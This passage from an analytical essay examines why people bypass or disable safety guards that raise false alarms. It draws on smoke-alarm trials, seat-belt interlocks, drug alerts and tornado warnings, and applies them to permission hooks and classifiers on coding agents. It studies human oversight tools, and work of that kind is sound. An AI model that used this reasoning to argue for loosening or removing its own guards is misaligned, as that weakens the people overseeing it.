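A similar outage on 5 December affected 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served and lasted about 25 minutes. While adjusting its firewall to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability, Cloudflare switched off an internal testing tool, which exposed an old bug. Only sites that used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's managed firewall rules went down, so those sites would have stayed online without the rules.

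Both outages came from errors that Cloudflare's code did not handle, not from a decision to fail closed. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concluded that when the bot module failed, the system should have let traffic through with a passable default classification. It also acknowledged that security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair. Some customers were also locked out of their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare bot check that had stopped working.

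By spring 2026 Cloudflare had changed how its systems handle unusable data. They now keep the last working configuration where possible, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". Where that isn't possible, Cloudflare has decided for each product whether it should fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Bot Management now fails open. Failing open is easier to accept for bot scores than for a login check, where it could admit anyone. During the November outage, Cloudflare's login service for customers' internal applications also failed, and nobody whose login failed reached the application behind it.

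Krebs on Security (2025) reports that during Cloudflare's November outage, some customers routed traffic around the company to get their sites back online, which also removed its firewall and bot protection. Aaron Turner of IANS Research roughly estimated that several well-known sites went without this protection during a window of about eight hours. The outage was shorter than that, so some sites may have stayed unprotected after Cloudflare had recovered. Other customers wanted to leave but could not reach the settings they needed to change. These customers were reacting to lost service, which shows that people may remove a security control because it has failed, even if they have no complaint about its rules.

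### Unclear messages and delay

According to Google's chapter on static analysis, developers react to a confusing or unimportant warning as they would to a false one. Developers surveyed at XTech showed signs of this too. Seven asked for a way to suppress particular warnings, although the scanner already had one, and four wanted better guidance on what to do about a warning.

Timing also affects whether people think a warning is worth having. Google's developers judged 74% of the errors to be real problems when the compiler stopped the build, but only 21% when the errors were found in code they had already submitted. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* attributes the gap to testing and code review, which catch many of the serious errors before the code is submitted. Late warnings therefore tend to be about the least important faults, in code that seems to work.

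Delay can waste more time than false blocks because it affects every action. Suppose a developer loses three minutes to each false block and an agent takes 200 checked actions in a session. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, false blocks would take up an average of 2.4 minutes per session. If the guard added two seconds to every action, the delay would add nearly seven minutes, which accuracy measures would not include. Rentier Digital's developer disabled the test hook because of this kind of delay.

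Google limits delay as well as errors. Sadowski and colleagues allow compiler checks to lengthen a build by less than 5% and expect code review analyses to finish within five to ten minutes. Speed matters even more for a fail-closed guard with a time limit, because every check that times out adds to d.

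## How people respond to repeated false alarms

People who lose patience with a safeguard can respond in several ways short of removing it, some of which leave much of the protection in place. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that nurses in a children's high-dependency unit responded to false alarms from bedside monitors by ignoring the beeping, changing the alarm thresholds, or turning the alarm off. An ignored monitor still beeps when a patient gets worse, so someone may respond, whereas turning the alarm off removes that chance.

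### Six responses, in order of lost protection

With a guard that blocks actions, the responses range from leaving a block for later to uninstalling the guard:

| Response | What the person does | What the guard still does |
|---|---|---|
| Slower response | Leaves the blocked action for later | Checks everything, and the action stays blocked |
| Approval by habit | Says yes to each request without reading it | Checks everything, but stops only what it blocks without asking |
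| One-off bypass | Lets one blocked action past | Checks and blocks every later action |
| Standing override | Exempts a whole class of actions | Checks everything outside that class |
| Disabling | Switches the guard off but leaves it installed | Nothing, until someone switches it on |
| Uninstalling | Deletes the guard | Nothing, until someone installs and configures it again |

Delay is less dangerous with a fail-closed guard than with an ordinary alarm. If a nurse responds late to an alarm, the patient may get worse. If a developer responds late to a blocked command, the developer loses time but is still protected, because the command can't do harm while it is blocked.

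People can approve actions by habit only when a guard requires their approval before letting an action through. If they approve everything, the guard stops almost nothing even when it works perfectly, and they are hardly better protected than someone who has uninstalled it. The order in the table is therefore only a rough guide. One narrow standing override may also reduce protection less than a hundred careless bypasses.

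Web browsers offer an example of a narrow override. A website's certificate helps a browser confirm that it has reached the right site, and browsers warn people when a certificate is invalid or out of date. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) describes how Firefox 3 users had to click through two pages of warnings, then fetch and view the certificate, before they could add an exception. The exception covered that site, and Firefox kept checking the others.

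A broad override can remove far more protection than the annoyance behind it would justify. Suppose a guard catches 90% of dangerous actions, its five rules each account for a fifth of those catches, and one rule produces 15 of the guard's 17 false blocks a day. If a developer can exempt that rule alone, most of the false blocks disappear and the guard still catches 72% of dangerous actions. If the only switch turns off the whole guard, the developer also loses the four rules that cause few false blocks. Developers who disabled the scanner Parry lost its working layers in this way.

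People can also start to ignore a whole group of alarms without changing any settings. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes a hypothetical air traffic control system in which the collision alert is often false and sounds the same as other alerts, such as the one for aircraft flying too low. Controllers might then start to disregard all of them. Security controls whose refusals all look alike could well have the same problem.

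### Disuse, compliance and reliance

The psychologist Robert Sorkin's short paper *Why are people turning off our alarms?* (1988) appeared the year after a fatal train collision that involved a silenced alarm. In January 1987, a Conrail locomotive passed signals and ended up in the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and at least 15 people died. The Los Angeles Times reported that investigators had found tape over a whistle in the Conrail cab that could have warned the engineer to slow down (*Warning Whistle in Train Disabled, Investigator Says*, 1987). Some engineers said that crews occasionally muffled the whistle because it annoyed them, though the engineer in the crash denied taping it. The whistle largely duplicated the signal lights in the cab, so crews may have found it annoying even when its warnings were correct.

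Research on automation has a broader term for this behaviour, "disuse", which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define in *Humans and Automation* as the neglect or underuse of automation. They name false alarms as a common cause, and trace many of these alarms to designers who ignore the base rate when balancing false alarms against misses, the mistake Axelsson found in intrusion detection. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* adds that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to minimise misses, and that most of the resulting alarms are false.

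"Disuse" covers both ignoring an alarm and switching it off, so it is easy to read too much into the research. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, for example, disuse means responding more slowly and less often. Participants in an experiment can therefore show a lot of disuse without switching anything off.

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance means carrying on as normal when there is no warning. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning for carburettor ice, which can make an engine fail. A pilot complies by dealing with the ice when the warning comes on, and relies on the system by not looking for ice while the warning is off.

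A developer complies with a guard by changing or dropping the action it blocked, and relies on it by letting an agent run unwatched as long as the guard blocks nothing. False blocks give the developer a reason to comply less. The reason to rely less comes from missed dangers, so a developer may dismiss every block as a mistake and still assume that any action the guard allowed must be safe. If that developer uninstalled the guard, they would have to start watching the agent themselves. On this account, false blocks alone should lead to bypasses more readily than to removal.

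In practice the division may be less neat. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that false alarms and misses affect people differently, but that people's dependence on a system may also vary with how obvious its errors are. A false block is very obvious because it stops the work, while a miss may go unnoticed for weeks. False blocks could therefore make a developer trust the guard less overall, even when it allows an action.

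### Laboratory experiments

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested how people respond when many alarms are false. They gave 138 students a demanding task that required coordination and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms varied in urgency, with green, yellow or red lights and matching cockpit sounds. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest took an all-or-none approach.

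Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Each response then has the same expected value:

expected value of responding = precision × harm avoided − cost of responding

If this is positive, the person should respond to every alarm, and if it is negative, to none. Someone who responds to a random quarter of the alarms misses three quarters of the real dangers and still wastes time on false ones. (If the colours and sounds helped the students guess which alarms were true, responding to only some of them would have made more sense.)

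Matching would remove most of a guard's protection, but not all of it. The forced-push hook in the earlier count had 90% recall and 27% precision, so a developer who accepted a random 27% of its blocks and bypassed the rest would stop about 24% of the dangerous actions. That estimate is probably too low, because developers can look at the blocked command before they decide. But developers at XTech complied with only about 49% of the secret scanner's warnings, no more than matching would predict from the scanner's estimated precision of 52% to 74%.

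People also respond more slowly to warnings that are usually wrong. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, studied how response time depends on a warning's precision and noted that precision is often low even for very sensitive detectors.

Not every experiment found that precision matters. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton and colleagues asked people to detect target alarms that made up 2%, 6% or 10% of all alarms, presented at intervals of one, four or eight seconds. Detection was affected by the speed of presentation but not by the share of targets. All three shares were far below the lowest in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, so precision may stop mattering once nearly every alarm is irrelevant. Picking out a target is also a different task from deciding whether an alarm deserves a response. Still, the result is a reason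 to count a guard's false blocks per hour as well as its precision.

Other studies found that people keep using poor warnings longer than they should. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. They adjusted only partly to the indicator's validity and kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Wickens and Colcombe similarly report that people may keep depending on an automated aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

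That 75% is the share of all verdicts that are correct, including decisions not to warn, so it is not a minimum precision for guards. The forced-push hook gave the right verdict on 949 of its 1,000 commands, which makes it 95% reliable by this measure, even though 73% of its blocks were wrong.

### The cost of putting up with a guard

Herley offers an economic explanation for why people reject security measures. In his view, ignoring security advice is often rational, because following it costs people more than they would lose to the attacks it prevents. If advice reduces the yearly chance of an attack by Δp, and an attack does harm H, then the advice is worth following only when:

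cost of effort < Δp × H

In one example, an attack affects 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to deal with. Even advice that prevented every attack would save the average user only six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses more time than it saves.

Herley makes the same comparison for phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He estimated US losses at $60 million a year, or about 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage, that would pay for 2.6 minutes of a user's time per year. Banks generally refunded the victims, so many users had even less to gain from avoiding phishing.

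Herley's most extreme example is the certificate warning. He could find no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that practically 100% of the warnings people saw were false positives. He still thought browsers should keep checking certificates, because the checks deterred attackers. Phishing sites almost never presented invalid certificates, since attackers preferred to use none rather than trigger a warning. A check can therefore be a useful deterrent even if almost all its warnings are false. Deterrence matters less for controls that guard against accidents, because accidents are not deliberate.

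The same test works for a developer who gets 17 false blocks a day, the number expected if the fast filter in Claude Code's auto mode checks 200 actions on its own. If each false block again takes three minutes, they take 51 minutes a day, or 187 hours over 220 working days. If 1 action in 1,000 is again dangerous, the agent would attempt 44 dangerous actions in that time, and the filter would stop about 41. The filter therefore saves time only if a dangerous action would have wasted more than about four and a half hours on average. With both stages of the classifier, false blocks would take about nine hours a year, and the break-even point would be about 15 minutes.

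This break-even point depends directly on precision:

break-even harm = time per false block × (1 − precision) / precision

A guard with low precision can still be worth having. If nine out of ten blocks are false and each false block takes three minutes, the guard is worth having when each correct block prevents more than 27 minutes of damage.

Whether the filter stays on also depends on who bears the harm it prevents. Suppose a typical dangerous action would waste one hour of the developer's time and nine hours of their colleagues' time. The filter would be worth keeping for the team, since ten hours is more than the four and a half it takes up, but the developer would save time by removing it. If the developer controls the switch, they may well turn the filter off even though the team would be better off with it.

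*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) describes a limit on people's willingness to make this kind of effort. The researchers interviewed 17 employees of two companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves and the company, and the researchers concluded that people comply up to a certain point and then less and less. If the developer in the example were willing to spend 20 minutes a day on the guard, six false blocks would use up nearly all of that time, and the other 11 would probably get little attention. Because the limit covers all security measures combined, a noisy guard could also make the developer less careful about unrelated tasks, such as encrypting a laptop.

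*“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), a larger study with similar findings, analysed interviews with 126 employees about why they broke security rules. It found that employees saw a conflict between security and productive work.

The economic account has two weaknesses. Herley treats users' rejection of advice as evidence that following it takes more effort than it is worth, which would make almost any rejection look rational. His phishing estimate avoids this circularity because it does not depend on what users did, but he admits that nobody knows how often many attacks succeed. A developer deciding whether to disable a guard rarely knows this either. The account also fits poorly with the experiment by Bliss and colleagues. People who correctly weighed the benefits and drawbacks of responding, but could not tell true alarms from false ones, would respond to all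 of them or none, but only about one student in ten did so.

### From inattention to removal

The laboratory experiments are evidence of inattention. Bliss and colleagues measured how often, how quickly and how accurately students responded to alarms, but did not test whether students would switch the alarms off. The economic account can predict that people will switch a control off, but only if doing so saves much more than the alternatives do.

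To compare them, suppose that the guard with five rules produces the 17 false blocks, 15 of them from one rule, and that bypassing a block after a quick glance takes ten seconds. This comparison excludes the few seconds or minutes it takes to change a setting once.

| What the developer does | Time lost to false blocks per day | Dangerous actions still stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every block properly | 51 minutes | 90% |
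| Bypasses every block after a glance | About 3 minutes | Only those obvious at a glance |
| Exempts the noisy rule and checks the rest | 6 minutes | 72% |
| Removes the guard | None | None |

Bypassing every block saves the developer 48 of the 51 minutes, and removing the guard saves only three more. On the economic account, the developer therefore has a strong reason to stop checking blocks properly but only a weak reason to remove the guard. Removal becomes attractive only if the other options get worse or removal is unusually easy.

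People may switch off an alarm if they can't simply ignore it. Shop staff can let an anti-theft alarm ring, and *A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft* cites a study in which staff responded to only 18% of 4,000 alarms. But an anaesthetist described alarms he couldn't ignore in a letter to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter. During short procedures, he had to deal with alarms every time a sensor fell off a patient's finger or a blood pressure cuff blocked a pulse. He wrote that excessive false positives lead many practitioners to shut their alarms off. A blocking guard is more like his alarms, because the work stays blocked until the developer does something. If the guard offers no quick bypass, the developer may remove it.

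The response also depends on which switches are available. If exempting one rule means learning a configuration format and disabling the guard means changing one word, even a developer who would prefer the exemption may disable the guard. In the table, exempting the noisy rule takes six minutes a day more than removing the guard, which the protection from the other four rules could easily justify. But if working out how to exempt the rule takes an hour, a developer in the middle of a task may never do it.

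A deadline makes people more likely to switch off a guard, because an hour matters more just before a release than it does the following week. It is also a bad time to make a lasting choice, and a disabled guard stays off after the deadline has passed, whereas a one-off bypass ends with the action it allows. However, the XTech survey offers only limited evidence about deadlines and none about removing a guard.

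A colleague's example can make removing a safeguard look safe. The engineers' remarks about the Conrail whistle suggest that muffling it was a known practice among crews, although they don't show that crews learned it from each other. Herley argues that users are often right to conclude from experience that a threat is small, since most people who ignore advice come to no harm. But a few people's experience is very weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents. If working without a guard carries a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, a colleague who tries it for a month has a 99.9% chance of avoiding one.

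## Trials and records in which false alarms led to removal

Household smoke alarms offer the best direct evidence on whether false alarms make people disable a safety device. The two common types differ in how often they sound when nothing is burning. Ionisation alarms sound when particles disturb a small electric current, while photoelectric alarms sound when smoke scatters light into a sensor. Ionisation alarms go off more often during ordinary cooking because they are best at detecting small particles, which cooking produces in large numbers. Researchers call these false alarms "nuisance alarms".

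### One device with two sensors

Randomly assigning sensors should make careful and careless households about equally common in both groups, so a large gap in working alarms can be attributed to the sensor. Comparing homes that have many nuisance alarms with homes that have few would not show whether nuisance alarms lead people to disable their alarms, because people who often burn food may also be careless about batteries.

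In *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality*, Mueller, Sidman and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned one of the two alarm types to each of 761 low- and middle-income households in King County, Washington. After nine months, 20% of the ionisation alarms were not working, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones. The most common reason for both types was a disconnected or missing battery. At 15 months, an ionisation alarm was still 2.7 times as likely to be missing or not working. On the nine-month figures, about one in seven households given an ionisation alarm had no working study alarm but would have had one if given a photoelectric alarm.

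The trial randomly assigned sensors, not nuisance alarms, so it does not prove that nuisance alarms caused the whole gap. But residents have to take the batteries out themselves, and Tormey, writing for the research centre that ran the trial, reports that nuisance alarms are the reason they cite most often.

An earlier study, *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes* (Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman, 2000), had similar results. It compared two villages given ionisation alarms with two given photoelectric alarms. After six months, homes with ionisation alarms had more than eight times the rate of false alarms, and residents had disconnected 19% of the ionisation alarms and 4% of the photoelectric ones. The study covered only four villages and did not assign the alarms at random, so local differences could have contributed to these results.

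| Study | Time after installation | Ionisation alarms working | Photoelectric alarms working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, not randomised | 6 months | 81% | 96% |
| King County | 9 months | 80% | 95% |
| Rural Iowa, alarm nearest the kitchen | 12 months | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Rural Iowa, alarm nearest the kitchen | 42 months | 80.0% | 86.4% |

These results support the premise that mistaken alarms lead to removal, but the effect is much smaller than the objection to noisy guards needs. Four out of five of the noisier alarms still worked in King County. By the formula given earlier, in which protection is coverage times recall, an ionisation alarm there would have had to detect about 19% more fires than a photoelectric one to make up for being out of action more often. In Iowa after 42 months, 8% more would have been enough. (Real alarms are harder to compare, because ionisation sensors usually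 react faster to flames and photoelectric sensors to smouldering.)

### Iowa after one year and after three and a half

The Iowa trial followed its households for much longer. A volunteer firefighter on the research team removed each home's old alarms and installed new ones. The sensor type and the battery, either ordinary carbon-zinc or long-life lithium, were assigned at random.

The type of sensor seemed to make no difference to whether alarms worked after a year. Yang, Peek-Asa and colleagues (2008), in *Smoke Alarms by Type and Battery Life in Rural Households*, tested 1,991 alarms in 643 homes and found 91.4% of the ionisation alarms and 93.5% of the photoelectric ones working, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet residents had reported false alarms from 12.3% of the ionisation alarms and only 5.4% of the photoelectric ones.

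The two types of alarm differed more in why they failed than in how many failed. Ionisation alarms made up 70% of the alarms with a missing battery and 82% of those with a disconnected one, which implies that about 46 ionisation alarms had a missing or disconnected battery, against about 17 photoelectric alarms. All other faults, including missing alarms, affected about 49 photoelectric alarms and 38 ionisation alarms, which narrowed the overall gap from 29 alarms to 18. People may therefore already have been disabling ionisation alarms, the noisier type, more often in the first year, although they may also have taken some of the missing batteries for other uses, such as a torch.

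Yang, Jones and colleagues, in *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?*, looked only at the alarm nearest the kitchen in each of 628 homes. In the previous year, 25.6% of households with ionisation alarms had noticed at least one nuisance alarm from that alarm, compared with 13.3% of those with photoelectric alarms. By 42 months, a gap of 6.4 percentage points had opened between the two groups in the share of alarms that worked (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 12.2), so the true difference could be close to zero or about twice as large.

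The gap between ionisation and photoelectric alarms was no smaller with lithium batteries, which can last up to ten years, than with carbon-zinc batteries, which have a short life. With lithium batteries, 83.6% of ionisation and 90.2% of photoelectric alarms worked, compared with 76.5% and 82.0% with carbon-zinc batteries. This suggests that the gap didn't arise simply because owners of noisy alarms failed to replace flat batteries, although that would explain why it took more than a year to show.

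The battery mattered at least as much as the sensor. Lithium batteries raised the share of working alarms by 7.9 percentage points, with no clear effect on nuisance alarms. A safety device can stop working for lack of maintenance, even when it doesn't annoy anyone.

### How much of the gap came from nuisance alarms

Yang and Jones's group also tried to measure how much of the sensor's effect passed through nuisance alarms, using a mediation analysis. After they adjusted for the battery and for household characteristics such as smoking, photoelectric alarms had 1.75 times the odds of working (the chance that an alarm works divided by the chance that it doesn't). When they added each household's report of nuisance alarms to the calculation, the ratio fell to 1.59. It should have fallen to 1 if nuisance alarms explained the entire gap.

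In the same calculation, alarms with a reported nuisance alarm had half the odds of working compared with those without one. Yang and colleagues concluded that ionisation alarms stopped working partly because of nuisance alarms, and noted that the sensor's own effect was no longer statistically significant. But it lost significance through a small shift in the lower end of the confidence interval, from 1.11 to 1.00. On the logarithmic scale that such models use, the sensor's effect shrank by only about 17%, leaving most of it unexplained.

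A rougher calculation gives a similar answer. The sensors differed by 12.3 percentage points in the share of households with nuisance alarms and by 6.4 points in the share of alarms that worked. For nuisance alarms to explain the whole 6.4-point difference, having one would have to lower an alarm's chance of working by about 52 points. Halving the odds lowers an 85% chance to about 74%, a drop of only 11 points.

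The analysis probably understates the role of nuisance alarms, because two problems would weaken the measured link. It covered only reports from the last 12 of the 42 months. A family that pulled out the battery in the second year would have had no nuisance alarms to report afterwards, so it would count as a household with an alarm that didn't work and no nuisance problem. The question was also yes-or-no, so a household that had set off the alarm once by burning toast would give the same answer as one whose alarm went off every evening.

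The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, because the trial randomised the sensors but not the nuisance alarms. Households with a smoker had more nuisance alarms (27.9% against 17.6%) and fewer working alarms (75.0% against 84.9%). The researchers adjusted for smoking, but households with nuisance alarms may have differed in other ways that nobody recorded. The randomised comparison of sensors is therefore stronger evidence than the estimate of how the effect came about.

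Peek-Asa, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *Smoke Alarm and Battery Function 42 Months After Installation*, analysed all the smoke alarms in the same trial, not just those near the kitchen. Of the devices with reported nuisance alarms, 69.3% still worked, compared with 83.1% of the rest. But nuisance alarms were uncommon, so 293 of the 343 devices that no longer worked, or 85%, had no nuisance report. Even allowing for nuisance alarms that residents forgot and devices that they disabled early, many of these 293 probably stopped working for other reasons.

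### London, where the noisier sensor lasted longer

A larger trial in London had the opposite result. In *Prevalence of working smoke alarms in local authority inner city housing*, Rowland, Curtis and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned five kinds of alarm to 2,145 households on two council estates. After 15 months, only 54.4% of households had any working alarm. The odds of having one were more than twice as high with an ionisation sensor as with an optical (photoelectric) one.

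The London alarms differed in more than the sensor. Two of the three ionisation models had a pause button, which silences the alarm for a while, and neither optical model had one. Some of the apparent advantage of ionisation may therefore come from the button. The best model combined an ionisation sensor, a lithium battery and a pause button, and 66% of those alarms still worked. The worst was the optical model with a zinc battery, at 36%. A benefit from the button would fit the idea that people remove a device less often when they can quiet it more easily, but the published comparison of sensors can't establish whether the button helped.

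Roberts, Curtis and colleagues (2004), in *Putting public health evidence into practice*, interviewed 58 adults from the London trial and concluded that distress from false alarms was the main barrier to using the devices. Of the 48 interviewees who had received an alarm, a third found it very sensitive. Three people described taking the battery out while they cooked, which leaves the alarm disabled if they forget to put it back.

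One mother's alarm had gone off falsely only once in about eight months, but she hit it with a broom until it broke because she had no other way to stop the noise. Her three-year-old was screaming, the ceiling was high, and she had forgotten how to silence the alarm.

The interviews also complicate the economic account of why people reject security measures. Herley argued that users often judge correctly that a threat is too small to bother with. But Roberts and colleagues found that these residents thought they were at high risk of fire and would recommend smoke alarms to others. Some disabled theirs anyway, because the alarm made meals stressful or disturbed the neighbours. (Only about one in five of the adults approached agreed to take part, and people with a bad experience may have been keener to talk.)

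Another London trial is sometimes relevant to arguments about removal because giving out smoke alarms had no detectable benefit. DiGuiseppi, Roberts and colleagues (2002), in *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms*, chose half of 40 deprived electoral wards at random and gave out 20,050 alarms, nearly all of them in those wards. Over two years, the rate of fire injuries there was 1.3 times the rate in the other wards, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.9.

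The researchers inspected a sample of council homes and found working alarms in 16% of those in the giveaway wards and 17% of those in the other wards. The programme had installed alarms for only 8% of recipients, and many of the rest evidently never put theirs up. DiGuiseppi and colleagues suggested that cooking smoke in small flats might have led some people to disconnect their alarms, but they did not investigate the reasons. The trial is weak evidence that false alarms explain why so few homes had working alarms.

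### Alarms that are nearly always false

Both types of smoke alarm have extremely low precision. In 2010 the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a US body that writes fire codes, commissioned a poll about household alarms. NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* reports that 43% of respondents had heard theirs go off. Of those, 73% blamed cooking and none blamed a fire. Respondents could give only one answer, and a poll will miss rare events, but the share of real fires was clearly tiny.

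Low precision alone does not drive people to remove a device. Smoke alarms generally have low precision, yet most of the Iowa alarms were still in place after three and a half years, probably because they seldom bothered anyone. Even among households with an ionisation sensor near the kitchen, about three in four reported no nuisance alarm in the last year. Alarms that sound so rarely could have a precision of zero and still give nobody a reason to remove them.

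Conditions were much worse in a Cape Town settlement where Pharoah, Zweig and colleagues followed 1,200 photoelectric alarms for a year (*Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements*, 2022). The homes were small, with low roofs, and many people slept in the room where they cooked. Steam, tobacco smoke, dust and insects set the alarms off more and more often, and many households took them down. The researchers did not report how many, and they had to abandon their monthly survey after two months because residents resented it.

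These alarms had a silence button and a tamperproof ten-year battery, so people couldn't disable them in the usual way and removed the whole device instead. The alarms also helped with 11 real fires that year, most of which neighbours put out or helped to put out. After some of these fires, a woman who had taken her alarm down asked for it back. People can evidently change their minds about a noisy alarm when they see it work, but most households will never have a fire.

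### The car that would not start

US regulators brought in the seat-belt interlock for most new cars of the 1974 model year. Unlike a smoke alarm, which only makes a noise, it kept the engine from starting until the driver and any front-seat passenger had fastened their belts. A sensor in the seat detected the passenger by weight, so a bag of shopping or a dog could also keep the car from starting.

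Drivers complained loudly about the seat-belt interlock, and some had it disconnected or found ways to fool it. In October 1974 Congress barred the government from requiring interlocks and limited any compulsory warning buzzer to eight seconds. Manufacturers soon dropped the interlock from new cars, so even drivers who had no objection to it lost it.

Most of the interlock's blocks were probably correct by the rule's own standard, despite the false blocks caused by shopping bags. Robertson (1975), in *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems*, observed belts in use by nearly 60% of drivers in cars with the interlock and under 30% in slightly older cars with only a buzzer and a light. Suppose 70% of drivers would otherwise have set off without a belt. An interlock that stopped all of them and wrongly stopped 10% of belted drivers would still have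 been correct in about 96% of its blocks.

Most drivers saw little danger in a short trip without a belt, and nearly all such trips do end safely. If only trips that would end in a serious crash count as dangerous, almost every block was a false alarm, even when the driver was unbelted. Similarly, a secret scanner can correctly identify a password while the developer sees no risk in leaving it there.

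The interlock roughly doubled belt use even though many people evaded it, so removing it reduced protection. Better sensors would not have prevented most of the anger, because drivers objected to the rule itself.

### A drug alert that changed prescribing and delayed treatment

Doctors override many of the warnings that hospital software gives them about dangerous drug combinations. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals of an alert that left doctors very little room to override it. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can make warfarin cause bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either this alert or standard practice.

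A response counted as successful if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% of 148 in the comparison group.

The trial nevertheless ended early because four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Based on the comparison group's rate, the alert changed about 85 additional orders, or about 21 for each known delay. That ratio doesn't show whether the alert did more harm than good, because most of those 85 combinations might not have caused serious bleeding, and the trial was not designed to count how many would have.

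This alert was removed because a false block could injure a patient, not because it annoyed doctors. That is a sound reason to withdraw a guard even if its users tolerate it. The earlier calculations for developers assumed that each false block took three minutes, but in a hospital a few rare false blocks can do more harm than hundreds of trivial ones. The average rate of false blocks is therefore a poor guide to whether the alert is safe.

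### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

Some people keep responding to a system that is often wrong. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined records of 495 alerts at US control centres, which warned controllers that two aircraft might be about to get too close. Nearly half of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between centres.

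The researchers found no evidence that false alerts had made controllers complacent. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they did not miss more true alerts or react to them more slowly. There was no sign that the unanswered alerts were real conflicts, and controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

This is good evidence against a simple "cry wolf" effect, in which every false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next one. However, controllers can see the aircraft on a screen and judge each alert, while the students in the laboratory experiments had little other information. The study also covered only a moderate range of error. At the worst centre, 42% of alerts were still correct, compared with 27% of the forced-push hook's blocks and almost none of the alerts from a kitchen smoke alarm. The study measured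 responses to alerts, not whether controllers would have switched the system off if they could.

### Conflicting evidence on tornado warnings

Around three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows in the area warned. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different shares of false alarms, controlling for other influences on the number of people hurt. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

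Casualty counts are a better measure than what people say they would do, but false alarms weren't randomly assigned, so areas with many of them may have had other disadvantages that the calculation missed. The calculation also doesn't show what people did when they heard a warning.

Later surveys of residents had conflicting results on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on tornado warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found no such link. Respondents who believed false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to say they would take shelter.

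In both surveys, people's beliefs about their county's false alarms did not match its record. This is hard to reconcile with the cry-wolf explanation, because residents would probably not lose faith over an error rate they hadn't noticed. They might react to a few memorable warnings without being able to estimate a rate, but the surveys aren't enough to confirm this. The casualty figures are still a reason for concern, but a strong effect on behaviour is unproven.

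### What separates the cases

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, does not explain which of these devices people kept. The interlock lasted about a year, although it was probably correct most of the time by its own rule. Most smoke alarms stay installed even though fires cause almost none of their alarms.

The number of interruptions per person explains removal better than precision does. The interlock could stop a driver on every trip, and a badly placed smoke alarm can go off at every meal, while someone in a county with many false tornado warnings may hear only a few in a year. One guard can interrupt people a hundred times as often as another with the same precision. The smoke-alarm trials are a better test of nuisance than of precision, because changing the sensor changed how many households had false alarms, but precision was close to zero with either sensor.

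What a person can do about a single false alarm also matters. A controller can look at the screen and carry on, but the mother in London and the anaesthetist who wrote about his alarms had to deal with a noise they couldn't ignore.

Removal also depends on who can turn the system off. Residents can take the battery out of a smoke alarm, and a driver could have a wire disconnected. Controllers and hospital doctors usually can't turn off an alerting system on their own, so studies of them are more likely to show that they ignored alerts than that they wanted the system removed. When individuals can't turn a system off, pressure may build on those who can, as it did on Congress.

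A developer who installs a guard on their own machine is in much the same position as the householder. The guard may interrupt their work many times a day, and they can remove it in seconds. The controllers' patience is therefore a poor predictor of what the developer will do. The King County trial is a closer match, although a hook that blocks a command every hour would be far more of a nuisance than most of the trial's alarms.

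## Coding agents: permission prompts, classifiers and the users who turn them off

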